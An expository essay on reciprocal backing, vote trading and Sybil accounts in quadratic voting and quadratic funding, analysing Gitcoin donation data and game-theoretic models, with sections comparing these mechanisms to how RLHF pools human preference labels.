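# Reciprocal backing in quadratic voting and funding, and collusion among the raters who train AI

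## Quadratic voting, quadratic funding and training AI on human preferences

Quadratic voting is a rule for group decisions in which casting v votes on an issue costs v squared credits. Quadratic funding applies the same arithmetic to donations. The money a project receives depends on how many people back it as well as how much they give, and a sponsor's subsidy covers what the donations don't. Economists designed both rules for people who decide independently, and both work less well when people coordinate. On Gitcoin, a crowdfunding platform that uses quadratic funding to pay for open-source software and other shared goods, project owners have donated to each other's projects, and each such donation draws extra subsidy. Pasquini (2020) measured this practice in *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* and called it reciprocal backing, which means supporting someone else's project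 in the expectation that they will support yours.

AI developers also combine many people's judgements into one result. They ask raters which of two AI responses is better and train models towards the responses that raters favour. Nobody has documented a ring of raters, meaning a group of real people who back each other, in this work. The comparison with quadratic funding therefore rests on how the systems are structured, and it requires the details of quadratic voting, quadratic funding and AI training.

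### Quadratic voting

The case for charging voters the square of the number of votes they buy rests on a short calculation, which Lalley and Weyl (2014) set out in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* before testing how far it holds. If a voter would gain an amount u from her side winning, and believes that each further vote raises the chance of winning by q, then one more vote is worth qu to her. Since v votes cost v², the marginal cost of a vote is 2v. She buys votes until the benefit equals the marginal cost, at v = qu/2. If everyone has the same q, a person who cares three times as much buys three times as many votes, and the vote total is proportional to the sum of what everybody stands to gain or lose.

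If one person values a proposal at 30 and two others would each pay 10 to prevent it, then with q at 0.2 the first buys three votes for 9 credits and the others buy one vote each for 1 credit. The proposal passes by three votes to two. With one vote per person it would have been rejected, although by these valuations it does more good than harm.

Votes are proportional to a voter's stake only under quadratic pricing, because only then does the marginal price rise linearly with the number of votes already bought. At a flat price per vote, anyone who valued a vote above the price would keep buying, and everyone else would buy none. If the total price rose with the cube of the number of votes, votes would grow only with the square root of the stake, so strong feelings would count for too little.

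The weak point is the assumption that q is the same for everyone. Lalley and Weyl show that q is nearly the same for most voters in a large population, but not for some with extreme preferences. When opinion leans one way on average, someone with very strong feelings on the losing side may find it worthwhile to buy enough votes to overturn the result alone. The probability of such a voter appearing is roughly inversely proportional to the number of voters, and Lalley and Weyl prove that the expected loss of value still falls towards zero as the population grows.

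Their model uses real money, which gives the rich an advantage. A later variant gives every voter the same budget of credits to divide among issues. Georgescu, Fox and colleagues (2024) formalized this variant for elections with several options in *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting*. Voters can cast negative votes to oppose an option. Four votes for one option, three against a second and one for a third cost 16 + 9 + 1 = 26 credits. Because the budget is fixed, spending more on one issue leaves less for the others. A voter with 100 credits who cares about two issues in the ratio four to three, and thinks a vote is equally likely to matter on each, does best to buy eight votes on the first for 64 credits and six on the second for 36.

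All of this assumes that each voter pays only for her own votes. The price of each additional vote rises separately for each person, so the same number of votes costs less when several people split them. One voter pays 100 credits for ten votes, while ten voters who cast one vote each pay 10 credits in total. Georgescu and colleagues regard this as the most worrying defect of quadratic voting, with or without a budget.

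### Quadratic funding and the matching pool

Quadratic voting needs a list of issues fixed in advance. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, wanted a rule that would let people propose projects as they went along and still solve the free-rider problem, in which everyone benefits from a shared good and each person leaves the paying to others. Their rule takes the square root of each donation, adds up the roots and squares the sum. If c₁, c₂ and so on are the donations to a project, its funding is

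F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²

If one donor gives 100, the project receives (√100)² = 100, which equals the donation, so there is no subsidy. If four donors give 25 each, the project receives (√25 + √25 + √25 + √25)² = (5 + 5 + 5 + 5)² = 400. The donors again contribute 100 in total, and the subsidy covers the other 300.

Expanding the square shows where the 300 comes from. The squared terms are the donations themselves, and the subsidy is the sum of the other terms. There is one for each pair of donors, equal to twice the square root of the product of their two donations. Four donors make six pairs, and each pair here contributes 50. As Pasquini points out, the subsidy therefore grows with the number of pairs, which is roughly proportional to the square of the number of donors. If a hundred people give 1 each, the subsidy is 9,900.

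The justification resembles the one for quadratic voting. In the example, one more dollar from any of the four donors raises the project's funding by about four dollars. A self-interested donor keeps giving until an extra dollar of funding is worth only 25 cents to him. That dollar is then worth a dollar to the four donors together, and any further funding would cost the group more than it gained. The result holds for any pattern of donations if donors think only of their own benefit, know enough about what others will give and ignore the cost of the subsidy. The first condition matters most for collusion. Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025), in *Fair Decisions through Plurality*, prove that if donors also care about one another's benefit, the formula gives a project more than its value to the community warrants.

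No sponsor can promise a subsidy that grows with the square of the number of donors. In practice sponsors put a fixed sum into a matching pool, and the organisers divide every project's subsidy by the same factor, k, so that the total fits. This factor is the total subsidy under the formula divided by the money in the pool. Suppose the pool holds 100, and the four-donor project, whose subsidy under the formula is 300, shares the round with one other project, whose subsidy is 700. The total is 1,000, so k is 10, and the two projects receive 30 and 70 on top of their donations. The four-donor project ends up with 130 instead of 400. If k stays the same, an extra dollar from one of its donors now raises its funding by about 1.30 instead of 4, so donors have much less reason to give.

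Miller and colleagues describe Gitcoin's rounds, each of which admits a vetted list of projects, runs for a set period and usually has between $50,000 and $200,000 to distribute. Most rounds also cap each project's share of the pool and pass any excess to the others. Pasquini puts k at around 10 to 20 in the rounds of late 2020, so projects were getting a tenth or less of the subsidy they would have received under the original formula. Because the pool is fixed, any increase in one project's subsidy reduces what the others receive.

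### Collusion and Sybil accounts

Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl named two central vulnerabilities of their own design: collusion, in which several people act in their mutual interest to the detriment of the other participants, and fraud, in which one person poses as many. Pasquini calls this kind of fraud a "Sybil attack", a term from computer security, and the accounts that such a person runs are Sybil accounts.

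Fraud is the easier of the two to picture. With k at 10, let one person open 20 accounts and give 1 from each to a project that simply pays into her own bank account. The formula yields (20 × 1)² = 400, of which 20 is her own money. Divided by k, the remaining 380 becomes a subsidy of 38, so she gets back 58 for an outlay of 20. (Buterin and colleagues give the figure as 40, because in this example they scale down the whole 400. Gitcoin's rule scales down only the subsidy, which makes the fraud more profitable.)

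If 20 real people take the place of the 20 accounts, give 1 each and share the proceeds, every number stays the same. An effective identity check stops the first scheme but not the second, since all 20 people are who they say they are. Buterin and colleagues call collusion the subtler and more pernicious problem for this reason, although they also think it is harder to sustain, because each member can do better by keeping her own money and still taking her share.

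They also distinguish two forms of collusion. It is horizontal when participants with similar goals combine, and vertical when someone with a stake in the outcome, such as the recipient of a subsidy, bribes participants to act in a certain way. Reciprocal backing by explicit agreement is horizontal. Pasquini adds that reciprocal backing may also arise without any agreement. The definition is then hard to apply, because two developers who donate to each other out of admiration for each other's work leave the same records as two who have struck a deal.

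### How preference labels train a model

After its initial training on large amounts of text, a language model can continue a passage fluently but does not reliably follow instructions or avoid harmful content. Developers have no formula for a good answer, and people are much better at recognising one than at defining it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on this ability to recognise good answers.

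Training AI on human preferences starts with a prompt and two candidate responses. A rater picks the better response, and the choice becomes a preference label. Some raters are paid workers. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) lists Mechanical Turk, Upwork and Scale AI among the places where developers have recruited them. Other raters are ordinary users who click a thumbs up or down.

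Next comes the step that turns choices into scores. The Bradley–Terry model gives each response a score r and assumes that the chance of a rater preferring response A to response B depends only on the gap between the two:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two responses, A and B, have equal scores, each has an even chance of being preferred. If A's score is higher by 1, A wins about 73 per cent of the time, and if it is higher by 2, about 88 per cent. Fitting the model means estimating the gap from the labels. If three quarters of them favour A, the gap that best explains them is about 1.1. Only the gap between scores affects these probabilities, so nobody has to say how good a response is in absolute terms.

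Developers cannot collect labels for every response a model might produce. They therefore train a second neural network, the reward model, to score responses to prompts, adjusting it until its scores predict the labels as well as possible. It can then score responses that no rater has seen. In the last step, the language model produces responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the language model near its starting point. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, warn that when this penalty is weak, a small error in the scores can greatly change the language model's behaviour. In the idealised version of the process, a gap of 1.1 between the scores of A and B multiplies the odds of A over B by three at one setting of the penalty, and by nine when the penalty is half as strong.

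### Pooled labels as votes

The Bradley–Terry fit treats labels from many people who disagree, sometimes for good reasons, as if they came from one person with slightly unsteady judgement. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that raters work under instructions, time pressure and the assumptions of their own culture, and may reward a confident answer that is wrong. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites research in which disagreement reflects ambiguous questions or differing values, and so carries information that averaging discards. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, say the fit constructs a "mythical" user whose tastes best explain everyone's choices at once.

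Training an AI on pooled feedback can harm a minority of its users. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot that advises school students on college admissions and learns from their feedback. Most of the users are well off and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training on the pooled labels teaches the chatbot to mention it less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but poorer students lose information they need to afford college.

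Siththaranjan and colleagues also identified the voting rule at work as the Borda count, an eighteenth-century method that scores each option by how often voters prefer it to the alternatives. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) illustrates it with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, green second and blue last, and the other three rank blue first, red second and green last. Red wins seven of its ten head-to-head comparisons, blue six and green two. Red therefore wins the Borda count, although three of the five people rank blue first.

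A Bradley–Terry fit also ranks the responses in Borda order. At the best fit, each response's predicted win rate, averaged over its possible opponents, must equal its win rate in the labels; if the prediction were too low, raising the response's score would improve the fit. Since a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, the scores rank the responses by their win rates in the labels, which is the Borda order.

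The theorem holds for a single prompt, with unlimited comparisons between responses drawn at random and with each response free to take any score. Real reward models have sparse data and must generalise across prompts, so they can depart from it. Halpern and colleagues also observe that many developers first reduce each comparison to the majority's choice. This yields the Copeland rule instead, which ranks an option by how many head-to-head majorities it wins. Among the five people above, blue beats both red and green by three to two, so blue becomes the winner. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) also cites a result that RLHF is consistent with pairwise majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) support the description "Borda-like" with their survey of the field, and that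 is probably as much as one can say about RLHF in general.

Whichever voting rule applies in a given case, the people who supply the labels are in effect its voters. The same is true of Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks AI models by users' choices between pairs of responses. Gölz and colleagues note that its scores come from the same kind of fit. Voting theorists have long known that people can gain by misreporting their preferences under the Borda count. Quadratic voting and quadratic funding have also had to deal with groups that divide their support among their members and with single people who pose as groups. Which of these weaknesses does pooling preference labels share?

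## Why backing each other pays, and how it resembles using fake accounts

In quadratic funding, a project gets no subsidy if its owner is the only donor. Once a second person donates, the matching pool pays out, whether that person likes the project or only expects a donation in return. Pasquini uses a small game to work out what two owners can gain by trading donations, and why they might fail to carry out the trade.

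### A game for two owners

Suppose two project owners each have 100 to give, and each counts any money that reaches her project as her own. Suppose also, for now, that the matching pool is unlimited. Each owner can give all 100 to her own project or give 50 to each project, and neither knows what the other will do.

If both owners split their money, each project receives two donations of 50. The formula turns these into (√50 + √50)² = 200, so each owner gains 100 after subtracting the 100 she spent. If neither splits, each owner gets her own 100 back and gains nothing. If only one splits, the other owner's project receives 100 from its owner and 50 from her partner. The formula turns these into (√100 + √50)² ≈ 291, so its owner gains about 191. The owner who split has spent 100 and gets back only the 50 she gave to her own project.

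| Net gain (first owner, second owner) | Second owner splits | Second owner backs only her own |
|---|---|---|
| First owner splits | 100, 100 | −50, 191 |
| First owner backs only her own | 191, −50 | 0, 0 |

The two owners face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by backing only her own project, whatever the other does. She gains 191 instead of 100 if the other splits, and gets 0 instead of losing 50 if the other doesn't. Both owners can work this out, so in a single round between people who have no reason to trust each other, neither splits and neither gains, although a deal would have given them 100 each.

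Buterin and colleagues had already made a similar argument about a larger group. In their example a hundred people each give 1,000 to one project and share the proceeds equally, and k is 10. The project receives (100 × √1,000)² / 10 = 1,000,000, so each member collects 10,000 and makes a profit of 9,000. If one member gives nothing, the total falls to 980,100 and everyone's share falls to 9,801. The defector has lost 199 and saved 1,000, which leaves her 801 better off than if she had paid. (Under Gitcoin's rule the figure would be 792.)

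The same calculation applies to every other member. In a large group that shares equally, a donation raises the donor's own share by only about 2/k of what she gave, which here is a fifth. Recruiting more members doesn't change this, because a larger group also divides the total among more people. Buterin and colleagues conclude that sharing the revenue is not enough to hold such a group together, and that it is likely to die "the death of a thousand cuts" unless its members monitor one another's payments and punish those who don't pay.

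They also point out a paradox. Quadratic funding is useful because people find it hard to coordinate on paying for shared goods; if they could coordinate perfectly, ordinary donations would be enough. Its sponsors hope to strengthen communities, but the rule is safe only if the donors don't already have strong ties outside it. Project owners who meet in round after round are likely to have such ties.

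### Repeated rounds

Gitcoin held a round every two or three months. It had closed eight by December 2020 and planned more. An owner who cheats her partner in one round may therefore need that partner in the next, and Pasquini shows that this can be enough to sustain the deal. Each owner splits her money until the other fails to do the same, and then never splits with that person again.

Whether the threat works depends on how much the owners care about later rounds. Let δ be the discount factor, meaning the value today of one unit of money that arrives in the next round. An owner who keeps the deal going receives 100 in every round, which is worth

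100 + 100δ + 100δ² + … = 100 / (1 − δ)

An owner who cheats gets 191.4 now and nothing extra afterwards. Keeping the deal is at least as good if 100 / (1 − δ) ≥ 191.4, so δ must be at least 0.48. Pasquini gives the same limit as an interest rate of 109 per cent per round. The deal survives unless the owners discount the future at a higher rate than that, which hardly anyone would do over two or three months.

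The discount factor also has to account for any doubt about whether there will be a next round. Someone who doesn't mind waiting, but sees only a 50% chance of another round with the same partner, has a δ of 0.5 and would be barely willing to keep the deal. If both owners know which round is the last, the deal collapses. Nobody has a reason to split in the last round, so a threat about that round can't deter anyone from breaking the deal in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Pasquini's result therefore requires a series of rounds with no known end.

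Even then, the result shows that two owners can sustain reciprocal backing, but not that they will. If each expects the other to give nothing in every round, giving nothing is still the best reply. The threat also works only if each owner can tell whether the other has donated, though in quadratic funding she can check the donations to her own project. And the temptation to cheat may be weaker in practice than in the game. The rounds that Pasquini studied lasted 16 and 19 days, so two owners could have donated in small instalments, each waiting for the other's before giving more. Neither would then have had 50 at risk at once.

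### Larger rings and a limited pool

In a ring of n owners, each divides her money c equally among all n projects, her own included. Every project then receives n donations of c/n, and the formula gives it

(n × √(c/n))² = nc

Each owner has paid c, so she gains (n − 1)c. If 25 members each give 100, every project receives 25 donations of 4 and ends up with 2,500.

A large ring can also survive broken promises. If only a fraction a of the members pay, a project receives a·n donations, and the formula yields a²nc. A loyal member comes out ahead if this exceeds the c that she paid, so Pasquini's condition is

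a > 1/√n

For a ring of 25 members, the threshold is 20 per cent. Five donations of 4 produce (5 × 2)² = 100, so a loyal member breaks even if four others pay as she does, and profits if more do. In a ring of two, the loyal partner loses money if the other defects.

This condition compares staying in the ring with never having joined, so it does not remove the temptation to cheat. A member of a full ring of 25 who keeps her 100 for her own project, and still receives 4 from each of the 24 others, gets (10 + 24 × 2)² = 3,364. She nets 3,264, which is 864 more than the 2,400 each member nets when everyone is loyal. If the others then exclude her, she loses 2,400 in every later round, which leaves her worse off overall if her δ is above 0.26.

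Real matching pools are limited, and the limit matters a great deal to small rings. If a fraction a of the ring pays under Gitcoin's rule, a project receives ac in donations and a subsidy of (a²nc − ac)/k. A loyal member breaks even when the two add up to c, or

n·a²/k + (1 − 1/k)·a = 1

With n = 25 and k = 20, which is at the upper end of what Pasquini treats as typical for k, this becomes 1.25a² + 0.95a = 1, whose positive solution is a = 0.59. At least 15 of the 25 members must therefore pay, three times as many as with an unlimited pool. This agrees with Pasquini's threshold of 60 per cent, but the general formula printed beside it has a plus sign where the solution needs a minus, and would require 135 per cent of the members to pay. The corrected formula approaches 100 per cent as k grows, because with hardly any subsidy members are just passing the same money round, and they get it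 all back only if everybody pays.

Each member of a complete ring gains (n − 1)c/k. For two owners with 100 each and k at 20, that is 5. A member whose partner cheats still loses 50, so the amount at risk has not shrunk as the gain has. The cheat nets about 57, made up of the partner's donation of 50 and only 7 in subsidy. The deal can last only if 5/(1 − δ) is at least 57, which means δ must be at least 0.91.

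Pasquini's proof for repeated rounds covers two owners and an unlimited pool. The same steps give the values below for other cases, assuming each member has 100 to give and the others exclude anyone who cheats.

| Members of the ring | Matching pool | Gain per member if all pay | Members who must pay for a loyal member to avoid a loss | Lowest discount factor that sustains the deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
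| 2 | Unlimited | 100 | 2 | 0.48 |
| 10 | Unlimited | 900 | 4 | 0.35 |
| 25 | Unlimited | 2,400 | 5 | 0.26 |
| 2 | k = 20 | 5 | 2 | 0.91 |
| 10 | k = 20 | 45 | 8 | 0.71 |
| 25 | k = 20 | 120 | 15 | 0.53 |

At a k of 20, two owners who care only about money would have little reason to back each other. They would earn 5 per cent, and the deal would break down if either saw more than about a one-in-eleven chance that it wouldn't continue. A ring of 25 more than doubles its members' money and requires much less patience, but somebody has to find 25 willing owners and keep track of who has paid. Pasquini concludes that collusion loses its appeal more slowly than one might expect as the pool runs short. This is true of large rings, but much less so of pairs.

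These figures treat k as fixed, but a ring's own subsidy raises k slightly, at the expense of everyone who shares the pool, including the ring's other members. Pasquini infers that owners gain more from partners in a different category of the same round. Each category has its own pool, so a donation that increases the partner's subsidy takes nothing from the donor's own project.

### The same payout from fake accounts

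An owner can reach the same result without partners. She opens n Sybil accounts, puts c/n into each, and donates all of it to her own project. The project receives n donations of c/n, as it would from a ring of n, so the formula again yields nc. With 100 to give, 25 accounts and k at 20, she gets back 220, the same as a member of a ring of 25.

The subsidy is unjustified for the same reason in both cases. Quadratic funding pays more to projects with many donors because having many donors normally means that many people benefit. But a project may benefit only its owner if its 25 donors are fake, or if they are real but 24 of them gave only to receive donations in return. Unlike Sybil accounts, members of a ring may also value one another's work, in which case they deserve some of the subsidy.

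The equivalence also means that a fraudster needs only two accounts to profit under Gitcoin's rule, which matches Buterin and colleagues' own formal definition for limited pools. The profit under this rule is (n − 1)c/k, so when k is 10, two accounts turn 100 into 110, and a ring of two does the same for each member. Buterin and colleagues say that the fraud becomes profitable only when the number of accounts exceeds k, which would require at least 11 accounts in this example, but they reach that threshold by scaling down the whole payout.

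Both schemes pay the same per project, but they have different requirements. A fraudster controls every Sybil account, so the fraudster doesn't need to trust anyone and can take the money in a single round. The number of accounts is limited only by how many will pass the organisers' identity checks, while a ring of real owners can include only people who trust one another and have projects in the round. However, a complete ring takes far more from the pool. When k is 20, one fraudster who splits 100 across 25 accounts extracts a subsidy of 120. In a ring of 25, every member extracts 120, for a total of 3,000.

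The two methods can be combined, and their effects multiply. If five owners who trust each other open five accounts each, and every account gives 4 to each of the five projects, each owner still spends 100. But every project now receives 25 donations of 4, as if it belonged to a ring of 25. An identity check that eliminated the extra accounts would reduce this to a ring of five and cut the gain per member from 120 to 20 when k is 20.

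### Trading votes under quadratic voting

People can gain similarly in quadratic voting by trading votes, with each person supporting the other's side on an issue the other cares about. Someone who spends 100 credits on one issue gets ten votes. If two people who care about different issues each split their 100 credits evenly between the two, each issue gets √50 votes from each person, or about 14.1 in total. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding*, prove that an even split is the best the pair can do and that it multiplies each person's voting power by √2. They were studying Optimism, a blockchain project that rewards useful work after it is done. In its first round, selected voters divided the money by quadratic voting.

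By the same calculation, a ring of n people multiplies the votes for each member's favourite issue by √n. If 25 people with 100 credits each spend 4 credits on every member's favourite issue, each person casts two votes per issue, and each issue gets 50 votes instead of the ten that one member could cast alone. In quadratic funding the gain is a factor of n, because the formula squares the sum of the square roots of the contributions, which also squares the gain.

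Fake accounts do more damage than rings here if each account receives its own allowance of credits. A person with 25 accounts and 100 credits in each can cast 250 votes on one issue, compared with 10 from a single account, so n accounts multiply the person's votes by n rather than √n. Where people vote with money or tokens they already own, a new account brings no new credits. Fake accounts and rings are then equivalent again, because dividing the same holding among n accounts multiplies its votes by √n.

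That factor can become large because the number of accounts can be enormous. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) estimates the cost of capturing votes at five organisations where holders of a crypto token vote on decisions. At one of them, the trading platform Uniswap, an attacker who spread about $75,000 over many accounts could match all the honest voters' power under quadratic voting. The same sum in a single account would provide less than half a per cent of the power required. With one vote per token, the attack would cost about 4,000 times as much, or some $300 million. At the other four organisations, the quadratic rule cut the cost of the attack by a factor of roughly 1,200 to 3,000.

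The discount is so large because the rule cuts the votes of honest large holders, who keep their tokens in one account, but barely reduces those of an attacker who splits his tokens across many. Charging for accounts makes the attack more expensive but doesn't end it. If each account costs a fee f, the attacker gets the most votes for his money by also putting f into each account. Each dollar then buys 1/(2√f) votes no matter how many he spends, so his votes are again proportional to his money, while everyone else's grow only with the square root of theirs.

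Real voters can betray a deal, just as project owners can. In the example with 100 credits each, if one voter spends everything on her own issue while her partner splits his credits between the two, her issue gets about 17.1 votes. His gets 7.1, fewer than the ten it would have had without a deal. Yu and colleagues argue that the exchange is therefore likely only when the same voters meet repeatedly, and they suggest changing the voters often. If voters value each vote equally, the threshold for δ is 0.41, by the same reasoning as for repeated funding rounds. To break up a deal between patient voters, rotation would have to reduce the chance that they serve together again to below about 40 per cent. The organisers would also lose some expertise, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge, because people who can judge technical projects are scarce.

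Simulations by Yu and colleagues suggest that a single deal does little harm to the overall result. They ran 10,000 simulated votes with 133 voters and 374 projects, and measured how far collusion changed the division of the money on a scale where 0 means no change. A colluding pair produced scores of 0.013 to 0.018. When projects instead asked their supporters to split votes among a colluding group, which is closer to reciprocal backing, most scores stayed low, though a few exceeded 0.1. Yu and colleagues deliberately simulated the smallest attacks that would work, so we can infer little about large rings from these results. A small effect on the overall division of the money also doesn't make the deal less attractive to the two people who gain from it.

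Georgescu and colleagues ask when a group can trade votes so that every option keeps the same vote total, no member spends more credits, and at least one spends less. Suppose two voters each cast ten votes for their own favourite, which uses 100 credits each. If each instead casts five votes for each of the two favourites, both options still have ten votes, but each voter spends only 25 + 25 = 50 credits. If each voter also splits the remaining 50 credits evenly between the two options, each option's vote total rises by a factor of √2, the same gain as before.

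The savings can be larger when group members disagree. In one of their examples, five voters cast 7, −9, 5, −1 and 1 votes on the same option, for a total of 3 votes at a cost of 157 credits. If they cancel out their opposing votes beforehand, one voter can cast two votes and another can cast one, which gives the same total for 5 credits. If each voter has a fixed budget, they can spend the credits they save on other options.

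Such opportunities are common. When all votes on each option point the same way, a loop in the voters' preferences can create one. For example, one voter may put more votes on X than on Y, another more on Y than on Z, and a third more on Z than on X. This is enough if at least one of these differences is greater than a single vote. Georgescu and colleagues expect almost every real electorate to contain such a loop. Their main defence is complete secrecy, in which voters can't prove to anyone how they voted. A partner who can't observe a betrayal can't punish it, so each voter gains by cheating, as in the one-round game. People who keep their promises without being watched could still trade.

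### Groups that want the same thing

Trading works between people who care about different issues. People who all want the same outcome can also coordinate, and the economist Robin Hanson argues in a blog post, *Collusion In Quadratic Voting*, that quadratic voting rewards such groups more than ordinary voting does. A bloc that votes together is more likely to decide the result than any member alone. Under ordinary voting, this gives members more reason to turn out and inform themselves, but the effect stops once they are sure to vote and sure how to vote. Under quadratic voting, they also have a reason to buy more votes, and that reason keeps growing as the bloc grows.

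Hanson later added a correction that groups also gain from trading votes internally under both systems, and that this gain doesn't run out either. A reader went further and called the argument exactly wrong. The reader imagined a family of rules in which v votes cost v to the power p credits. Quadratic voting has p = 2, and one person, one vote is the extreme case in which p is infinite, because no amount of credits buys a second vote. The reader suggested that people gain more by colluding when p is larger.

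The reader is right about vote trading. A ring of n that divides its credits evenly multiplies each member's votes by n to the power (1 − 1/p). This factor is 1 at a flat price (p = 1), √n under quadratic voting (p = 2), and approaches n as p grows. Twenty-five people with one ordinary vote on each of 25 issues can put all 25 votes behind every member's favourite, a gain of 25 times, while quadratic voting would give them a gain of five times. But this doesn't answer Hanson's point about blocs that agree. Twenty-five people who want the same thing have 25 votes under ordinary voting, however well they coordinate, but can buy more under quadratic voting.

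Weyl (2015) shows in *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting* that a bloc of n people who maximise their joint benefit will buy n times as many votes as they would have bought separately. In the earlier example with money, one person valued a proposal at 30 and bought three votes for it, while two opponents with 10 at stake bought one vote each. If the opponents act as a pair, an extra vote has a 0.2 chance of protecting their combined stake of 20, so it is worth 4 to them together. Each buys votes until the marginal cost, 2v, reaches 4, which happens at two votes. The proposal then fails by four votes to three, although it would have done more good than harm.

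Here too, each member does better by letting the other spend the credits. An opponent who goes back to one vote saves 3 credits and gives up a vote worth only 2 to her. The temptation to leave the spending to others is weaker when a few people try to overturn a lopsided result. Once the others have bought half of the votes needed, the remaining half become much more valuable because they can now decide the outcome.

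Weyl estimates how large a group would have to be to do serious harm, using California's 2008 referendum on same-sex marriage as a model. He assumes the worst case, in which the colluders are the people with the most extreme preferences on the losing side. If they cooperated perfectly and nobody expected it, between three and seven might be enough. A group whose members had no reason to defect would need nearly 100 people. If other voters knew that such a group was likely, they would buy more votes, and the group would need about a thousand members. These figures are approximate, and Weyl does not prove the results behind them, but he is at least 90 per cent confident in those results.

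In the same model, one person with extreme preferences would have to pose as one or two dozen voters to make a significant difference if nobody suspected fraud, and as hundreds of thousands if others partly anticipated it. A fake identity is less effective than a real ally. A fraudster who poses as ten people still spends according to one person's stake in the result, while ten real allies bring ten stakes as well as the lower price of dividing votes among several people.

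## What the Gitcoin data show

The fact that project owners can gain by backing each other doesn't show how often they do it. Pasquini looked for reciprocal backing in Gitcoin's donation records from two rounds in late 2020. In round 7, which ran from mid-September to early October, 1,234 people gave to 249 projects. Round 8, in December, had 4,953 donors and 444 projects.

The median donation in round 7 was 4.75 DAI, a digital currency that tracks the dollar, and four out of five were below 10. The average donor backed almost seven projects, and one in five backed more than ten. Members of a ring would give in this way, and so would people who like many projects and know that the matching pool rewards a large number of donors.

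### How little a pair could earn

The return on a deal between owners depends on the scaling factor k, which rose quickly. The subsidies due under the formula generally exceeded the pools within four days in the three main categories, which were applications (DApps), infrastructure and community projects. By the end of round 7, k was about 20 for applications and infrastructure and 12 for community projects. In round 8, with smaller pools and four times as many donors, it approached 50 in the first two categories and 120 in the third. When new sponsors enlarged the three main pools by a quarter during round 7, k dipped but soon climbed again.

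Two owners with 100 DAI each would gain 5 DAI apiece from a deal if k were 20, but less than 1 if k were 120, with 50 still at risk. A ring of 25 could have earned 20 DAI per member even at a k of 120. But owners didn't know the final k when they donated. Gitcoin's site showed an estimate of the subsidy a donation would bring at that moment, so an owner who made a deal on the first day may have expected far more than she got.

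Pasquini calculates k from the plain formula, but Gitcoin had already modified it. In the discussion under *Pairwise coordination subsidies*, a Gitcoin representative wrote that the official round 7 results used a variant that limits the subsidy any two donors can draw together. Two owners with large sums to exchange would therefore have earned even less.

### Donations that came back

Pasquini used Gitcoin's records of each project's team members to trace donations between teams. A donation from someone on project A's team to project B counts as reciprocal if anyone on B's team also donates to A. For every project, Pasquini plotted the number of projects that its team had backed against the number whose teams had backed it in return. The best-fit line has a slope of 0.20, so a team that backed ten more projects than another typically received reciprocal backing from two more. For projects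 in different categories, the slope was 0.23.

Pasquini summarises this result by saying that at least 20 per cent of contributions are reciprocal. This is a share of the donations that project teams made to other projects, not of all donations. Donors without a project of their own cannot take part in reciprocal backing, and Pasquini doesn't say how many of the 8,450 donations in round 7 came from them. The definition also ignores amounts, so a team that receives 100 and returns 1 counts as having reciprocated.

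Pasquini describes 20 per cent as a lower bound in the introduction, but concludes in the results that reciprocal backing is present only "to a small extent". The figure is a lower bound because Gitcoin's data may omit some team members, whose donations then go uncounted. The extent is small because reciprocity could explain no more than a fifth of what the registered teams gave. Both descriptions are reasonable, but neither gives a minimum or maximum for the share of donations that owners made in order to get one back. That share could be above 20 per cent if unregistered team members made many such donations, or close to zero if friendship or coincidence explains nearly all the reciprocal backing.

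### A test of motive

Pasquini tried to separate strategy from goodwill. Owners who trade donations for subsidy should prefer partners in other categories, because each category has its own subsidy pool. If categories made no difference, the share of reciprocal donations going to other categories would match the share of projects in them. The results for round 7 were as follows.

| Category | Projects outside the category | Reciprocal donations that went outside it |
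|---|---|---|
| Community | 67% | 71% |
| Applications (DApps) | 67% | 56% |
| Infrastructure | 77% | 76% |
| Matic | 91% | 21% |

Only the community projects fit the prediction, and only by about five percentage points. Application teams did the opposite of what was predicted, and infrastructure teams showed no clear preference. Pasquini doesn't give the number of donations behind the percentages. If there were 100, chance alone would often produce a five-point difference.

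Pasquini leaves the last row out of the discussion because the Matic category, for projects connected with one particular network, was small. Its 19 teams reciprocated mostly with one another, as we would expect of people who work on the same technology. But this pattern also fits the strategic reading, because k was only about 2 in that category. Two Matic owners with 100 DAI each could gain 50 apiece by splitting their money. If a Matic owner made the same deal with an application owner, the Matic owner would still gain 50, but the application owner would gain only 5 and so have much less reason to keep the bargain. Pasquini's prediction holds only where k is similar across categories.

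The expected percentages are also questionable, because people tend to give within the field they know. The number of projects in other categories is therefore a poor guide to where a team would donate without any deals. A fairer comparison would use the same teams' unreciprocated donations. If application teams sent only 40 per cent of those donations outside their category, the 56 per cent in the table would support the strategic reading.

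### How much reciprocity to expect by chance

The slope of 0.20 has no baseline for comparison. When people give to many projects out of a few hundred, some project owners will back each other by chance, and Pasquini doesn't estimate how many.

According to the published totals, donations in round 7 filled 8,450 of the roughly 307,000 possible pairings between 1,234 donors and 249 projects, or 2.75 per cent. A team of one average donor would therefore back any given project about 3 per cent of the time, and a team of three about 8 per cent. By this rough estimate, 20 per cent is well above chance.

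But owners who donate may not be average donors. If two team members each chose 25 projects at random, there would be a 19 per cent chance that at least one of them backed any given project. Depending on the size of the teams and how many projects they gave to, the observed rate could be seven times what chance would produce or about the same. Popularity matters too, because a project with hundreds of donors will probably have some donors whose own projects its team supports.

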